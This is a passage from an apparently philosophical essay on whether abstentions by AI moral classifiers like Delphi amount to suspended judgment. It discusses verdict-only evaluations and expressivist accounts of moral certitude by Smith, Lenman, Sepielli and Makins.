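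A version of this test could be used on fact-checking models without new human labels, because negating a claim should swap SUPPORTS and REFUTES and leave CONFLICTING and INSUFFICIENT unchanged. If a model answered CONFLICTING to "face masks cause hypoxia" but SUPPORTS to "face masks do not cause hypoxia", then either it had a verdict that its first answer didn't report, or it had no stable verdict.

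Language models can attempt every row of the table, including the conditional. A good result would be stronger evidence than a blank, although a model might pass by imitating how undecided people talk. Testers could make imitation harder by spreading the questions over a long conversation and using the model's earlier answer to settle a practical choice.

### Evaluations that score only verdicts

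Few published evaluations would detect any of these differences. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and *ClarifyDelphi* is the clearest example. In most evaluations, the model receives a single question about a fixed story and gives one reply, so it has no chance to request a fact and use the answer. The reviewers' search ended in July 2025, so the counts omit much recent work.

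Very different systems can get the same score if only their verdicts are scored. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 cases correctly and abstain on the rest. One abstains whenever a story mentions religion, and the other abstains on the 20 cases that people find hardest. Both are 80% accurate if abstentions count as errors and 100% accurate if they don't.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so evaluators should stop looking for a "ground truth" in such cases. They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, which means that its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable ones.

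The proposal concerns verdicts, but it would suit abstentions well. An evaluator can tell that it is reasonable to withhold judgment about the dinner, and unreasonable to withhold it about torturing someone for fun, without knowing the correct verdict on the dinner. Reasons would matter even more for abstentions than for verdicts, because they show whether a model abstained over a conflict or a missing fact. However, none of the 69 papers checked whether a model's stated reasons had led to its verdict.

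### The case for uncertainty

Suppose two programs run the same network. The first prints a verdict whenever one label has a probability above 0.5, and the second requires 0.75. Both assign "wrong" a probability of 0.52 for the dinner, so the first prints "wrong" and the second prints a blank. If the first program has a verdict, it is hard to see how the second could lack one, since the higher minimum changes only what the program prints.

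A second argument applies to classifiers like Delphi. Their developers train them to predict what people would say, so a middling score reflects uncertainty about what people would say. "Would most people call this wrong?" and "Is this wrong?" are separate questions, and a pollster could settle either one while undecided about the other. If suspended judgment is directed at a question, as Friedman argues, then being undecided about the first question does not amount to suspending judgment on the second.

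Kilov and colleagues make a similar point with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at arithmetic. By the same reasoning, when it abstained, it would be predicting that people get stuck on the question, even if the sum was easy.

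These two arguments are in tension, because according to the first, the abstention hides a moral verdict, and according to the second, the classifier never had one. Together they support a narrower claim, that the abstention hides a weak forecast of other people's verdicts. A reader who saw the unreported 0.52 would learn a little about how crowdworkers judge such cases, but nothing directly about the dinner itself.

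### The case for withheld judgment

The opposing argument is that a slight lean is no more a verdict in a network than it is in a person. On this view, whether a state counts as a verdict depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

Suspended judgment can instead be defined by a range of confidence. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends one such view against an objection from Friedman. On this view, believing something means giving it a probability of 1, disbelieving it means giving it 0, and any precise probability in between is suspension. But a softmax with finite scores never gives exactly 0 or 1, so no classifier that uses one would believe anything. A system that gives "wrong" 0.999, prints the label and blocks the action would count as having suspended judgment. At least for machines, this view seems to put the boundary between belief and suspension in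 the wrong place.

The game-playing agent about to take a lantern from a stranger's house shows what a suitable role might look like. If its moral classifier outputs "wrong", the agent leaves the lantern and drops any plan that depends on it. If the output is "permissible", it takes the lantern if it would be useful. If the output is "no judgment", it looks for the owner, prefers a route that doesn't need a light, and draws no conclusion about whether it may take the candles as well. The "no judgment" output affects both what the agent infers and what it does, in ways that neither verdict would.

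This also answers the argument about the two programs. Both contain the same network, but only one goes on to treat the dinner as wrong. Similarly, if two people lean slightly toward the same verdict, and one jumps to a conclusion while the other keeps thinking, only the first has made up her mind.

An abstention can have this role without a trained label, because a developer can connect a threshold to the same behaviour. But a blank that appears on a screen and affects nothing else in the system doesn't have the role. Most of the classifiers in the table produce blanks of this kind, so their abstentions are better read as uncertainty.

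Philosophers disagree about how much the role has to include. Friedman holds that suspending judgment, like curiosity, involves some interest in getting an answer, though a person needn't be acting on that interest at the time. The agent that looks for the lantern's owner might meet this condition. McGrath separates agnosticism, inquiry and suspension, and counts only agnosticism as an attitude of the same general kind as belief. On that account, an agent could be neutral about the lantern after giving up looking for an answer. A developer who sides with Friedman therefore has more to build, because the system must treat the question as open as well as avoid both answers.

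### Learning to withhold from other people

A sceptic could object that a "no judgment" label added to Delphi would only predict that people would withhold judgment, and that a model can confidently predict indecision in others without being undecided itself.

This objection also applies to the other labels. If "no judgment" is only a prediction because the network learned it from people's answers, then "wrong" is only a prediction too, and the sceptic can't claim that a moral verdict of "wrong" lies behind the abstention. If a label learned from people can be more than a prediction, then the training doesn't show that "no judgment" is only a prediction.

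The origin of a response may not determine what it is. Children learn from adults which questions are hard, and at first they may say "it depends" only because their parents do. We credit them with their own view once they apply the phrase to new cases for relevant reasons and sometimes disagree with their parents about it. The same standard seems fair for a network, though training a network only to match people's answers doesn't reward it for disagreeing with them.

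A variation on the test with added facts could distinguish the two states. Suppose the label for the dinner is "no judgment". The researcher adds either that the friend had cancelled on the person twice before, or that everyone voting on the case belongs to a club that never criticizes its members. A forecast of the votes should respond to either fact, but a judgment about the dinner should respond only to the first, because the club's habits have no bearing on whether skipping the dinner was wrong.

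Deferring to other people's opinions is sometimes sensible, so the researcher has to choose the fact about voters carefully. A club that never criticizes anyone, for example, offers no opinion to defer to.

The sceptic is probably right about a Delphi-style network with one added label and no other changes. Its training rewards it for matching people, even when they decline to judge because a story is long and dull. The objection doesn't apply to a system that also uses the label the way the lantern agent does and passes the test about voters.

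### Whether moral confidence comes in degrees

So far, we have assumed that 0.52 could in principle measure confidence that an act is wrong. This poses no special difficulty for cognitivists, who think moral judgments are beliefs, because beliefs can be more or less confident. Expressivists (also called noncognitivists in this debate) think moral judgments are closer to desires, and it is less clear what 52% of such an attitude would be.

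In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, first published in 2002, Smith (2009) uses this to argue against noncognitivism. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, explains that Smith identifies three ways moral judgments vary. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment, importance is how much they think is at stake, and robustness is how stable their confidence is when new information arrives. Someone can be equally sure that lying and torture are wrong while thinking torture far worse, so certitude and importance vary separately.

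A desire has a strength, which can be more or less stable over time. Stability can account for robustness, but that leaves strength to represent both certitude and importance. A strong desire not to lie could mean either that the person is sure lying is slightly wrong or that they half-suspect it is terrible.

Smith considers adding a second desire, so that valuing honesty means desiring to desire it. The strength of the outer desire could represent certitude, and the strength of the inner one importance. Smith objects that the two could just as well be swapped, and that the proposal gets motivation wrong. The person only wants to have the inner desire, so its strength doesn't motivate them, and they would always act on the stronger outer desire. But a faint suspicion that something is terrible sometimes outweighs near certainty that something else is slightly wrong.

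A classifier that follows Chow's rule treats these features separately. The probability p corresponds to certitude, and the penalties of 5 and 1 correspond to importance. Robustness would correspond to how little p changes when someone adds facts. Because p alone does not measure importance, a high score does not indicate strong condemnation. A classifier can give "wrong" a probability of 0.99 for both jumping a queue and murder.

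#### An improved self

Lenman replies that a noncognitivist can let beliefs contribute to the judgment. On one of his proposals, judging that I ought to keep my promises is a desire to keep them, based on the thought that an improved version of me, perhaps one who is clever and fully informed, would want me to. Certitude is my confidence about what this improved self would want. Lenman is quite sure that his would want him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether it thinks he should be married by now. Importance is the strength of the desire I imagine my improved self having. How much I actually care is separate from both, which leaves room for weakness of will.

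If this account is right, moral doubt is a kind of doubt about what someone would want, which weakens the complaint that a descriptive classifier is unsure about people and not about the act. The complaint still has some force, because Delphi predicts the answers of actual crowdworkers, who may be badly informed, and the classifier has no desire to conform to what they say. Lenman offers the account only as a counterexample to Smith and does not claim that it is true.

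#### Degrees of being for

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any noncognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem, which concerns the meaning of moral words inside longer sentences, can also answer Smith. The answer builds on Schroeder's account, on which thinking an act wrong is being for blaming people for it. As Bykvist and Olson (2012) describe the answer in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, being for and blaming are two attitudes, so each can have its own strength. The degree of being for is certitude, and the degree of blame is importance.

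| | Mild blame | Severe blame |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | Sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong | Sure that murder is a major wrong |
| Weakly for | Doubtful that arriving late is a minor wrong | Doubtful that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong |

Degrees might also help with a gap in Schroeder's theory, which can't distinguish someone who has suspended judgment about stealing from someone who has never thought about it. The first person could be partly for blaming thieves and partly for not blaming them, while the second has neither attitude. But having both attitudes to some degree isn't enough to define suspension, because someone who starts to weigh the question, leans slightly one way and then forgets about it could have the same degrees.

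The degrees also need a maximum, because nobody can be more than fully certain. Yet it always seems possible to want something more strongly. Sepielli borrows a solution from probability theory, where the chance that something either happens or doesn't is 1. In his version, everyone is for "blaming or not blaming" to degree 1, and nobody can be for anything more strongly than that.

Bykvist and Olson find this absurd for an attitude that is supposed to guide action. Suppose someone is for blaming people for an act to degree 0.8 and for not blaming them to degree 0.2. Sepielli's rule makes the person more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. This pattern is fine for belief, since "it will rain or it won't" is more certain than "it will rain". But nobody who prefers being happy has an even stronger preference for being either happy or not happy. It is also unclear what being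 for "blaming or not blaming" would motivate anyone to do, since everyone will do one or the other anyway.

They raise several other problems:

- Depression can weaken a person's motivation to praise charity work without making the person any less sure that it is right.
- A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but not be for blaming murderers, because blame would reduce overall happiness.
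- Someone can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true, but it is hard to compare the strength of a belief with the strength of being for something.
- Intentions don't clearly come in degrees, so Sepielli needs to show that being for does.

The example of depression seems the most damaging, since it separates confidence from motivation in a way that almost everyone recognizes. Sepielli could reply that "being for", which Schroeder doesn't identify with any familiar attitude, is less sensitive to mood than ordinary motivation. But the less "being for" resembles motivation, the less it explains why moral judgments move people to act, and explaining this was one of the main attractions of expressivism.

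#### Doubt as conflict

In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) argues that noncognitivists don't need to add anything, because ordinary desires already have a third feature, which is that they can conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who couldn't decide between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. The student knew he wanted to do both, and his doubt came from the conflict between the two desires. For Makins, people are more ambivalent when the opposing reasons are stronger and more evenly balanced, and more ambivalence means less certitude.

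Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, which put people with two strong opposing feelings in the middle along with people who had no feelings either way. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the two sides separately. A classifier with two softmax probabilities has the same limitation, because it gives 0.5 both to an act with powerful considerations on each side and to an act that hardly matters. A developer could separate the two cases by training one score for the reasons against an act and another for the reasons in its favour, without requiring the scores to add up to one.

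However, ambivalence doesn't always match moral doubt. By Makins's measure, two weak reasons that balance exactly produce only a little ambivalence, yet they can leave a person completely unsure whether a small lie is wrong. Makins also sets aside people who divide their confidence between moral theories, say 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, arguing that hardly anyone outside philosophy thinks this way. A moral classifier is one of the few things that does assign such numbers, so this exception matters more for machines than for people.
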